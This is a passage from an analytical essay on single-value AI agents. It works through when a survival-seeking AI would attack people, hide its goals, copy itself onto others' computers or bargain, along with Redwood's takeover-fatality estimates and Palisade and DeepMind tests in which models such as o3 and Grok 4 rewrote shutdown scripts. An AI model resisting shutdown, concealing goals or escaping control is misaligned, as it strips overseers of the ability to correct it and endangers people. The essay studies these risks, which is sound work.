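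The figures also depend on people being the source of nearly all the danger to the agent. If people account for only 0.2 points of a 1 per cent hazard rate, and fires, floods and worn-out parts make up the rest, getting rid of people leaves a rate of 0.8 per cent. The agent's chance of surviving the century then rises only from 37 to 45 per cent, and an attack has to be about 82 per cent likely to succeed to improve the agent's chances.

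A known shutdown date has the opposite effect. If engineers are certain to erase the agent tomorrow, it has nothing to lose, so any chance of success is enough reason to try. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that an AI that learns a newer version is about to replace it might act against people even if it isn't at all confident that its plan will work.

Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of survival, the agent would still remove the last small danger that people pose if it could do so without risking or reducing its own safety. In this example, people are safe only while attacking them is risky or while they are more useful to the agent alive than dead.

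### Alternatives to force

Ring and Orseau mention that an agent might find a safe state "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating". It might also spread itself out or make itself useful.

Dispersal works very well if the agent counts a copy's survival as its own. Suppose ten copies each face an independent hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, and none is replaced. The chance that at least one lasts the century is about 99 per cent, the same as a single copy would get from a hundredfold cut in its hazard rate. The agent may have to break into other people's computers to spread, but it doesn't have to hurt anyone. The calculation assumes the risks are independent, but a worldwide search for the agent's code could catch all ten copies in the same week. Dispersal also doesn't help an agent that values one piece of hardware.

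An agent with ten copies of itself has little to gain from an attack. If failure would destroy every copy, the agent needs to be about 99 per cent sure of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If failure would destroy only one copy and make the others no easier to find, about 37 per cent is enough. Spreading out copies therefore reduces both the agent's need to use force and the danger to it of doing so. Which effect is larger depends on how well the copies can hide.

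Hiding can help a weak agent survive. A small program on a forgotten server may last for years because nobody is looking for it, although it can't easily get failing hardware replaced. An agent can also operate openly but hide its goals, as Bengio and colleagues expect a self-preserving AI to do while it is weaker than humanity.

Bargaining would stop some agents from attacking. Suppose people promise to leave the agent running if it behaves, and this lowers its hazard rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of winning would have attacked before the deal, but now does better by keeping the peace. However, the agent has to believe the promise, and it would still break the deal if its chance of winning were 95 per cent. Bengio and colleagues expect this kind of breakdown. They compare a lasting agreement to the peace between two countries with nuclear weapons,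 which holds because neither can be sure of destroying the other safely.

An agent can lower its hazard rate by being useful, without promising anything. A hospital won't lightly switch off the system that runs its patient records. People are useful to the agent too, since they run power stations and replace broken parts. If killing them cut the annual hazard rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent but breakdowns added 5 percentage points, the agent's chance of surviving a century would fall from 37 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Until robots can do the repairs, the agent has a strong reason to keep enough people alive and working.

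An agent that is kept running because it is useful can also harm the people who rely on it. If it manages a hospital's records, for example, it has a reason to sabotage the trial of a cheaper replacement.

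## An agent that values only efficiency

Efficiency is a ratio of output to resources, and each of those terms could mean many things, so anyone building an efficiency agent has to define both. A survival agent requires only one such decision, which is what must survive.

Suppose a bus burns 30 litres of diesel per 100 kilometres and a car burns 6. An agent that maximises distance per litre would scrap the bus. But if the bus carries 40 people and the car carries one, the bus needs only 0.75 litres to move each passenger 100 kilometres, so an agent that maximises passenger-kilometres per litre would scrap the car. It would also overcrowd the bus, since the ratio doesn't include comfort.

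### The best ratio and the largest total

Even when the output and the resources are clear, people use "efficiency maximiser" for two different agents. If $q$ is the output and $c$ is the amount of resources used, an efficiency agent maximises $q/c$, while an output maximiser maximises $q$. Suppose each has to choose among these ways of making some product:

| Choice | Output | Energy used | Output per unit of energy |
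|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Large plant | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Both plants | 110 | 85 | 1.29 |
| Sixteen small plants | 160 | 80 | 2 |

If only one plant can run, the output maximiser chooses the large one and the efficiency agent chooses the small one. The efficiency agent wouldn't run both, and would close the large plant if it were already open. Expansion raises efficiency only when it adds more output per unit of resources than the current average, and the large plant adds only 1.25 units of output per unit of energy.

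The output maximiser's favourite is the row of sixteen small plants. The efficiency agent is indifferent between sixteen small plants and one, because the ratio is 2 either way. So an agent that literally values only efficiency may shrink its activity instead of seizing the world. If it could make one unit by hand from 0.1 units of energy, it would do that and close everything else. (It can't do better by making nothing from nothing, unless its designer assigns a high value to zero divided by zero.)

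Omohundro's efficiency drive is a means to greater total output. In his San Francisco lecture, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) said that a system that wastes less "can do more stuff". "Maximise energy production" is also a goal about total output, though it may sound like an engineer's efficiency target. In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) includes it, along with maximising capital, among the goals he examines in asking whether benevolent-looking objectives could be dangerous.

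An efficiency agent could still have reasons to grow. Many processes are more efficient on a large scale. A big boiler, for example, loses less heat for its size than a small one. Research is another reason. Suppose the agent can spend 100 units of energy on research that raises the small plant's ratio of output to energy from 2 to 3, and that the research counts towards its total energy use. After making 600 units of output, it has used 200 units of energy on production and 100 on research, so its overall ratio is still 2. After 6,000 units the ratio is 2.86, and after 60,000 it is 2.99. The ratio approaches 3 without reaching it, so a strict maximiser always gains by making more, just as an output maximiser does.

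If the agent's efficiency ratio leaves out the resources it uses for research, the agent has no reason to limit them. It might take over any number of other people's computers to find a design that saves a thousandth of a unit of energy. An efficiency agent therefore stays small only if the ratio counts everything it uses and a small operation has the best ratio.

### Cutting whatever counts as a cost

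An efficiency agent can do serious harm even if it stays small. Suppose one runs a hospital and values only the number of patients treated per pound. The hospital treats 100 patients a year for £1,000,000, or £10,000 each. Ten of them are severe cases whose treatment costs £600,000. If the agent turns those ten away, it treats the other 90 for £400,000, or about £4,444 each. This more than doubles the number of patients treated per pound, but the ten who are turned away may die.

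The agent would then turn away those of the remaining 90 patients who cost more than the average of £4,444, because this improves the ratio again. Turning them away lowers the average, which puts some of the other patients above it. Eventually the hospital treats only the cheapest complaint, perhaps a splinter.

An output maximiser with a budget of £1,000,000 would also put the severe cases last, because each costs £60,000, enough to treat about 13 of the others. But once it had treated the 90 cheaper patients, it would spend the remaining £600,000 on the severe cases, whereas the efficiency agent would rather leave that money unspent.

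A different measure of output would change who suffers. Suppose the agent values years of life gained per pound, and treatment gives each severe patient 30 more years and each of the others a tenth of a year. A year of life then costs £2,000 in a severe case and about £44,000 in a milder one, so the agent treats the severe cases and sends away everyone with a broken wrist. If it were required to treat everyone, it could comply by giving these patients the cheapest thing that qualified as treatment, which might be an aspirin.

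The agent can also harm people other than patients. It has a reason to cut nurses' wages, cleaning and night staff wherever this saves more than it loses in output. It can also shift burdens onto people outside the hospital. If it discharges patients two days early, their families nurse them unpaid and the hospital's ratio improves, though the total amount of work may be the same or greater. Counting the families' time in the ratio would help, but the designer would have to think of it, and of everyone else the agent could burden.

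### The resource balance principle

Omohundro's *resource balance principle* describes how a maximiser divides limited resources among its parts. His example is the design of a human body, which has only so much room for a heart and lungs. A bigger heart pumps better and bigger lungs take in more air. If a little extra space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should take some from the lungs. The best design is the one where a little more space would help equally in either place. In symbols, if part $i$ gets an amount $x_i$ of the resource, then

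$$\frac{\partial EU}{\partial x_1}=\frac{\partial EU}{\partial x_2}=\dots=\lambda$$

for every part that gets anything. Here $\lambda$ is the expected utility that one more unit of the resource would add. A part that would never add as much as $\lambda$ gets nothing.

Suppose an agent that maximises output runs a brickworks with a kiln, a drying shed and a small garden where the staff eat lunch. It has balanced the kiln and the shed so that another square metre of either would add two bricks a day. The garden adds no bricks, so the agent gives its land to the kiln and the shed until no garden is left. If rested staff made more bricks, the agent would keep some garden, but no square metre that added fewer than two bricks a day. It wouldn't add a bench just because people liked sitting there.

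Omohundro applies the same principle to memory, arguing that a rational system would keep a memory only to make better decisions later. It would store in full what it learned from meeting a tiger, compress or merge less useful memories, and delete those that would never help. Elsewhere, Omohundro writes that such a system would try to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count towards expected utility. People keep many memories that don't help them make decisions, such as the smell of a grandparent's kitchen.

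The same principle applies to a maximiser that cares about people, but that agent would include the staff's enjoyment of the garden in what each square metre contributes. An output maximiser that ignores their enjoyment might still leave the garden alone if it had land to spare. An efficiency agent that ignores their enjoyment and counts water among the inputs it tries to reduce would stop watering the garden even if the land had no other use.

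### Efficiency through competition

Competition could have similar effects even if no one built an agent that valued only efficiency. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom imagines minds that run as software and can copy and change themselves. Minds that spend all their resources on productive work can make more copies of themselves than minds that spend some on hobbies or friendship. Over time, the minds that only work make up a growing share of the population.

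Even a small advantage would be enough. Suppose the two groups start out equal, and the full-time workers increase by 10 per cent a year while those who take some time off increase by 9 per cent. After a century, those who take time off are about 29 per cent of the population, and after five centuries about 1 per cent.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, life becomes endless, dull work. In another, minds outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until no conscious person remains. The economy might be richer and more inventive than ever, but nobody would be left to benefit. Bostrom thought preventing this could require worldwide coordination to change what competition rewards.

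He returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises him as saying that artificial minds may lose consciousness if it isn't the most effective way to earn wages. Qualities that evolved when they were useful may disappear once they stop being useful. But nobody knows whether a mind could do everything people do without being conscious, so this part of the argument is much less certain than the loss of leisure.

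The economist Robin Hanson also expects fierce competition, but he views the result more favourably. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of "ems", computer copies of particular human brains. Most earn barely enough to exist, though they work at least half their waking hours. Most are copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work, and they love their jobs. They live mainly in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, illness or intense pain, and Hanson concludes that to most of them "it seems good to be an em".

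Hanson thinks low incomes are likely in the long run whatever the technology. *Good News About Subsistence* quotes his reasoning. If some people keep passing on a tendency to double their numbers every century, and the economy grows more slowly than that, income per head must fall until people can't afford more children. His argument assumes people remain free to have as many children as they can afford.

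Bryan Caplan, another economist, replied in a 2016 Econlib post that Hanson greatly overstates how good these lives would be. Hanson points out that nearly all animals, and nearly all people until a few centuries ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan answers that this would not comfort a parent whose child faced such a life. In another 2016 Econlib post, he argues that Hanson tacitly assumes ems are as human as we are.

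That assumption explains much of the difference between Hanson and Bostrom. Hanson starts with copies of human brains and follows them through an era that may last only one or two calendar years. Bostrom asks what would become of such minds if competition could keep altering them. Hanson could be right that the first ems would enjoy their work even if Bostrom is right about their distant successors.

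In the discussion below *Superintelligence 18*, one commenter argued that ems who cared about pleasant surroundings would lose out to ems who ignored them and put all their mental capacity into their jobs. The reply was that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. That seems right for a luxury that uses almost no resources, such as a handsome virtual office, but long friendships and idle afternoons take up working time. They would survive only if they made ems work better, or if ems had some protection from competition.

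Hanson asks people to carefully consider their descendants' lives from the descendants' point of view before rejecting such a future. This advice is reasonable, but it can't help with Bostrom's last scenario, in which the descendants have no point of view. In *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson admits that he gave little thought in an earlier essay to how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be.

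Markets may also select for something other than real efficiency. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) models firms that buy artificial workers but observe their performance only through noisy signals. Market prices reflect those signals and can in principle reward firms for using machines whose aims fit efficient production, but this effect is weaker because the machines are not fully transparent. A machine that only appears efficient might therefore sell nearly as well as one that is efficient.

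### Whether efficiency leaves more for other people

People usually welcome efficiency because a process that uses fewer resources leaves more for everyone else. The small plant in the earlier example uses 5 units of energy, while the large one uses 80. If the neighbours can have the other 75, they may be better off near an efficiency agent than near an output maximiser, although they get much less of whatever the plant makes.

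The benefit disappears if the agent has a use for what it saves. An output maximiser puts every saved unit of energy into further production. Similarly, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because cheaper power made engines worth using in more places.

An efficiency agent might also keep resources without using them. If its ratio counts only the energy it burns, it can fence off a whole coalfield as a reserve without lowering its score, which keeps everyone else from using the coal.

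In Hanson's em economy, population growth uses up most of the gains from efficiency. Humans still live comfortably because they own investments in that economy, and the institutions that protect ems' property also protect human property. Bostrom worries that people in such a world might scrape by on small savings or state support. *Superintelligence 18* is more hopeful, provided that people have some investments, nobody takes too much of their property, and the human population doesn't grow too fast. In either case, people's income depends on what they own and on whether ems respect that ownership.

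The £600,000 the hospital saved could help the ten patients it turned away if another hospital received the money and had room for them. If efficiency agents ran all the hospitals, the money would stay unspent and no hospital would admit the patients.

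## Whether the survival agent would do as much harm as the efficiency agent

A survival agent could be just as deadly to people as an efficiency agent that seeks the largest total output, though the survival agent might take less of the rest of the universe. If efficiency means only the best ratio of output to resources, the efficiency agent may stay small. The survival agent is then probably more dangerous, because it has a reason to act against anyone who could ever destroy it.

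In the table, the efficiency agent values only the ratio.

| | Survival agent | Efficiency agent | Output maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants from people | Repairs and power, until machines can supply them, and no threats | Cheap work, and as few costs as possible | Work, until machines do it better, and then land, energy and matter |
| Whether it is ever satisfied | Never quite, because some risk always remains | Yes, if it reaches the best possible ratio | Not while it can make more |
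| How far it expands | As far as expanding makes it safer | Hardly at all, if a small operation has the best ratio | As far as it can reach |
| When it bargains | When a deal is safer than a fight | When a deal improves the ratio | When a deal yields more of the product than force would |
| What world it leaves | A heavily guarded machine and nobody able to harm it | A tiny, thrifty operation, with everything else it ran closed down | Factories and their product |

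The agents also differ in how they respond to being switched off. Suppose an efficiency agent's score is its total output divided by the total resources it has used. If it has made 1,000 items from 500 units of energy and expects to continue at the same rate, its score will be 2 whether or not someone unplugs it tonight. It would resist only if it expected further work to raise the ratio, for instance because it had just used energy on research and hadn't yet made much with the results. A survival agent scored only on its running time would resist in both cases.

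### The case for equal harm

All three agents give people's welfare zero weight, so they differ only in their reasons for doing things that hurt people. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons why an indifferent AI would kill everyone. First, the AI could use the energy in living things and the sunlight they depend on. Second, people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival even if people were not. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them forever.

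The second reason is especially strong for a survival agent, because it may lose everything it values if a rival defeats it. A paperclip maximiser that has to share the universe with a rival still gets a lot of paperclips.

A survival agent wouldn't solve this problem by keeping out of the way. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky remarks that if OpenAI's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build a new one. His point is that AI companies won't settle for unambitious machines, but a survival agent in those woods would also have good reason to see the new AI as a threat.

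*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists what they would expect a superintelligence to do whatever its goals were. It would hide copies of itself, build factories that needed no human help, stop anyone from creating competitors, and protect its power supply against pandemics and nuclear explosions. Nearly all of this would also help a survival agent, at least one that counts its copies as itself. So an output maximiser and a survival agent might act almost identically for a long time.

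Özkural is less sure that a survival agent would be a menace. He expects it to do anything for physical immortality, perhaps using up whole galaxies, and then to do nothing except maintain itself. He also warns that it would see every other intelligent being as a potential threat. Yet he thinks it would "likely be quite peaceful" if it had plenty of energy from a star and no obsession with true immortality. That exception describes an agent that stops seeking more safety once it is safe enough, whereas a maximiser has the obsession by definition because it never stops.

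A survival agent's need for upkeep would protect people only until machines could do the work. Soares compares people with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. The horses that remain are there mostly because some people like horses, but a survival agent wouldn't keep people for that reason, because it values only its own survival.

If the survival agent stopped expanding at the edge of the solar system, it would spare anyone living farther away, whom an output maximiser would eventually reach, but stopping there would not help the people who had lived on Earth.

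### Gains that shrink and gains that don't

A survival agent that is already safe has little to gain from becoming safer. If it wants to be running at the end of the century, cutting its hazard rate from 0.01 per cent a year to 0.001 per cent adds only about 0.009 to its chance. A slight second value could outweigh that. Suppose its utility were

$$U = S + w\,h$$

where $S$ is its chance of lasting the century and $h$ is 1 if people are doing well and 0 if they are gone. Suppose also that it could make the cut by killing everyone, at no risk to itself. It would refuse if $w$ were more than 0.009. For the next tenfold cut, a weight of 0.0009 would be enough.

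The same weight wouldn't help people much while the agent was in danger. Going from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent adds about 0.54, so an agent with a $w$ of 0.01 would kill everyone for that gain if the attack were sure to work. Until the agent had become fairly safe by some other means, people would have to rely on the chance that an attack would fail.

The gains also shrink for only some survival agents. An agent that values its total years of life is close to an output maximiser whose product is years. Each tenfold cut in its hazard rate multiplies its expected life by ten, so its care for people would have to be worth more years each time to outweigh the gain.

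An output maximiser's gains needn't shrink either. Yudkowsky gives the Earth's share of the Sun's light as about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. If a machine could make 10¹⁸ paperclips a year from all of that light (an invented figure), the Earth's share would be worth about 450 million paperclips a year. A machine that valued people's survival as much as 100 million paperclips a year would take the light. It would still do so after capturing a thousand more stars, because each extra paperclip would be worth as much to it as the first. An output maximiser with diminishing returns would be easier to restrain, as in the Bit Universe, where a tiny weight was enough once the agent was rich.

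None of this protects people from an agent with strictly one value, because when $w$ is zero even the smallest gain is enough.

### Seven kinds of harmful system

Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, sorts harmful systems into seven categories, from bad to worse "according to one ethical scale":

- *Sloppy*: designers meant the system to be safe but made mistakes.
- *Simplistic*: nobody meant it to do harm, but it has harmful consequences.
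- *Greedy*: its utility rises with the matter and free energy it controls.
- *Destructive*: its utility rises as it uses up free energy, the faster the better.
- *Murderous*: its utility rises when it destroys other systems.
- *Sadistic*: its utility rises when it thwarts other systems' goals.
- *Sadoprolific*: its utility rises when it creates as many other systems as possible and thwarts their goals too.

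If their designers meant no harm, all three single-value agents would count as simplistic, but they might act like worse systems. The paperclip maker would be hard to tell from a greedy system, although it wants matter and energy only as a means. A survival agent would resemble a murderous system while others threatened it. Once those others were harmless, it would have no reason to attack them, whereas a murderous system would seek out others and might even build some to destroy them. The efficiency agent is nearly the opposite of a destructive system, because it wants to use as little energy as possible.

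A system low on the scale could still kill more people than one higher up. A simplistic system might kill everyone, while a sadistic one would have a reason to keep its victims alive. Omohundro thinks most simple utility functions lead to harmful behaviour. Once designs for powerful systems are widely available, he says, a simple change to the utility function would be enough to turn one into any of the seven kinds. He also expects that safe systems will need more resources to keep up with harmful ones, because the harmful ones have no safety limits.

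### Bargaining with a destructive agent

Agents in the later categories look especially hard to stop, because people seem to have nothing to offer a system whose only goal is destruction. Omohundro credits Bostrom with a possible answer. If the destructive agent might lose a fight, the other side can offer it a better chance of destroying at least something, in return for leaving a protected zone alone.

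Suppose two sides are fighting over ten planets and each has an even chance of winning them all. The destructive agent values each burnt planet equally, so it would prefer a deal that lets it burn seven to a fight that lets it burn five on average. The other side might also prefer keeping three planets for certain to an even chance of keeping ten, if each extra planet matters less to it than the last. For example, if it values planets by the square root of their number, the fight is worth 0.5 × √10, or about 1.58, and three safe planets are worth √3, or about 1.73.

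If the destructive agent had a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight for all ten planets, it would expect to burn nine on average, so it would only accept a deal that gave up less than one. The other side would still prefer a guaranteed half a planet to a one in ten chance of keeping all ten. But if the destructive agent were certain to win, no deal could be better for it than fighting.

In the arrangement Omohundro describes, the two sides would build a new agent to replace them both. Its utility function would reward destruction outside the zone and the other side's goals inside it. He warns that the changeover would be very dangerous for both sides and offer many opportunities for deception. Each would need strong assurance that the other was keeping to the terms, perhaps through mathematical proofs about the system carrying out the agreement.

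A survival agent might refuse to merge in this way, because if it counts only its own code as itself, the merger would end its existence. People would have to offer it safety instead, such as a secure power supply and a promise not to shut it down. An output maximiser could agree to merge if the new agent was likely to make more paperclips than the maximiser could get by fighting.

People could bargain without being as strong as the other side. Omohundro thinks a defender could hold out for a long time against a stronger attacker, unless the attacker had a large enough multiple of the defender's resources. Nobody knows how large that multiple would have to be.

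Diminishing returns on the AI's side would also make a deal easier. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AIs to prefer, for example, a certain $40 to a half chance of $100. An AI with no diminishing returns would take the gamble, because it is worth $50 on average. An AI with the wrong goals that preferred the $40 might accept a modest payment instead of risking a rebellion. The version on the website of Forethought, a research group, suggests that 10 cents a day might be enough, though it gives reasons for paying more. It also accepts that this wouldn't work on an AI whose rebellion was almost certain to succeed.

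### Whether slight care would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied beneath Soares's post that an AI in full control would gain very little by killing people, by his guess between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on preserving the environment and even on treating fictional characters well. With so little to gain, even a slight preference would probably decide whether the AI let people live or killed them. Christiano thinks minds usually have messy preferences, and he sees no good reason to be confident that an AI wouldn't care at all whether people lived.

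Yudkowsky and Christiano could both be right, even though they seem at first to disagree about how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity. Yudkowsky is answering people who think the size of the solar system will protect them from an AI that doesn't care about them at all. He compares an AI that could spare the Earth's sunlight to Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he gives as $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to about $77 of that fortune, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Christiano is discussing an AI that does care a little, and Yudkowsky adds that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted.

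They disagree about how likely that care is, and whether it would be the right sort. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, argues that an AI's other preferences would distort any slight care it had. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise alter them. It might also grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to be destroyed, or value all animals almost equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

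These examples show that "caring about people" can mean many things, but some of the examples require an AI that never checks whether people like what it is doing. Christiano replies that someone who tries to help and finds that the help is unwelcome will normally try something else. An AI that had learned something like ordinary kindness probably would do the same, but one with a crude rule about people's wishes might not, and nobody can yet say which kind of AI is more likely.

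A comment on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raises a different objection, that developers who could shape an AI's goals well enough to make it truly care about people would probably also have prevented it from taking over. This is a reasonable worry, but human history suggests that an agent can care about others and still take over. People care a little about wild animals and have taken over most of their land.

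Another dispute is about what "slightly" means. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on another site, a critic imagined someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. Without a wish for variety, that person would spend the whole budget on peaches, not 1 per cent of it on apples. In the same way, an AI with a small fixed liking for people wouldn't give up a whole galaxy to spare the Earth. The post's author replied that he meant a willingness to give up perhaps a billionth of one's resources, however rich one becomes. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't keep people alive. The paperclip maker with the small fixed weight on people is the kind of agent the critic described.

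The Redwood post, which calls the subject very speculative, estimates that if AIs with the wrong goals seized nearly all power, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Protecting people while industry expanded would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. The post gives a chance of around 70 per cent that the AI would have a small motive to keep people alive and that this would be enough to prevent deaths from the expansion. It might not be enough if the AI was very impatient, if several AIs were racing each other, or if the AI never got round to something it cared about so little.

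But according to the post, small motives to spare people probably wouldn't prevent many of the deaths that happen while AIs are taking power or making sure they keep it. Preventing those deaths would require a much stronger concern for people. A survival agent's main reason to kill people is to stop them from threatening it, so slight care would remove less of the danger from it than from an output maximiser that was willing to give up a small share of its resources.

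## What tests and incidents show about current AI systems

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt with a number called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The reward is a single number, but it is not necessarily the trained system's utility function. If it were, the system would be a single-value agent that wanted as much reward as it could get.

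### Whether training gives a model one value

Turner, who helped prove the theorems on power-seeking, thinks it is a mistake to assume that an agent trained with reward will want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes led the robot to the bin, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The presses would strengthen a wish to have the button pressed only if the robot was already acting on that wish.

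Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. If it started pressing the button itself, it would become one that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. A robot whose goal is to clear rubbish has a reason to avoid that, much as Häggström's paperclip maximiser usually has a reason to keep its goal.

Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so Turner argues that it favours seeking anything that reliably goes along with reward as strongly as seeking reward itself. For example, if a robot gets a reward only for reaching the only red object in a room, a robot that seeks red things will score as well as one that seeks reward. He also points out that natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes but didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass them on.

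Turner's argument is less secure for language models. He says in the essay that he hasn't analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a model already trained on text. Such a model has already read about reward, so it may have some reward-seeking thoughts for training to strengthen. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagrees with Turner more broadly, arguing that a wide range of reinforcement learning methods do make reward the agent's goal.

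Even if Turner is right, a trained model could still have only one value. The robot, for example, might care only about rubbish. His argument means that researchers can't infer a model's values from the reward its developers used, so they have to study what the model does.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether models fail consistently or at random. They split a model's error into two parts:

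$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Suppose two delivery robots should stop at house 10. One always stops at 14, and the other stops at 6 half the time and at 14 the other half. Both always miss by four houses, so both have an average squared error of 16. The first robot's error is all bias, because it always misses in the same direction. The second's average stop is right, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first robot and 1 for the second.

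Researchers gave models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family exam questions in science and general knowledge, software bugs to fix, and questions about AI safety, usually sampling at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Harder questions take longer, which could explain some of this, but longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time to one question about being disconnected, whereas one would expect an agent that cared only about staying on to answer consistently.

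Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were, if anything, less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics objected that the measure doesn't support this. A blogger, RobertM, points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on how large the errors are. A delivery robot that missed the right door by a few centimetres, sometimes left and sometimes right, would count as completely incoherent even though it was very good at its job. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that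 the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the possible answers than a short one, so the extra variation might come from the questions, whichever model answers them.

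Hägele and colleagues think the objectives in their tasks were well specified, which is the study's most important limit for the argument about single-value agents. They say that if a model were trained on a bad objective, they would expect the consistent part of its error to dominate as it became more capable. A paperclip maximiser would fail in this way. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that the models it tested were steady maximisers, but little reason to expect a more capable model with a bad objective to be harmless.

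### Models that interfered with their own shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, tested what models would do if a shutdown interrupted their work. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering questions.

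Chin reports that in the first trials, OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a later, larger version with thirteen models. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when the instructions explained that it should let the shutdown interrupt its task, and 2 per cent when they said that shutting down took priority over everything else.

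Palisade's models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the shutdown happen. Their behaviour looks like the chess robot guarding its socket, but it may have been unclear which instruction mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested this explanation in a similar set-up, mainly with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command to shut itself down.

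| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance word about a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| A clear statement that the shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with the news that a newer model will replace this one and its own copy will be wiped | 100% |
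| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. In the first row, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs, but in many of the others it just tried to save its work or hand in its answers early, rather than sabotage the shutdown. With the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully, in 500 runs each.

The final row is the most direct evidence on whether the models act like the chess robot or a survival agent. None of the models resisted shutdown after handing in their answers to the maths problems. A model that wanted to stay on only to finish the problems would have no reason to resist at that point, but a survival agent would have as much to lose as before. The fourth row is also evidence against a strong wish to survive, though neither result rules out a weak one.

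The Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini was often suspicious of the set-up, and this seems to have encouraged resistance, though a model that suspected a test might also comply in order to look harmless. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. That share rose to 89 per cent in the version that told it in advance to comply. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from Gemini trying to solve what it took to be a trick question.

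Palisade's researchers agree that the models resisted largely to complete their task, and say they never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive. The remaining disagreement is about what that implies. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that this was exactly the reasoning Omohundro and Bostrom had warned about. In the commenter's view, the models inferred that staying on would help with their task, and gave way only because they prioritised explicit instructions. A reply defending the post distinguished between resisting shutdown because it would interrupt the present task and having learned to preserve oneself in general. The tests support only the first explanation. But the chess robot's reasoning also starts from a particular task, and a model that takes on increasingly long tasks would have more occasions to reason the same way.

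Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from the tests. He says that no model was causing significant harm when it resisted, that one study of one task is weak support for a broad conclusion, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The last point is true only of the versions with clearer instructions. Without them, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and users don't always write clear instructions.

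According to Chin, Palisade also found more resistance when it told models that nobody would ever run them again. But Gemini complied every time when it was told that it would be wiped. Perhaps the threat increases resistance only when the instructions leave some doubt about what to do. In December 2025, Palisade moved the test from a simulated computer to a robot, and instructions to allow the shutdown again reduced the resistance without eliminating it.

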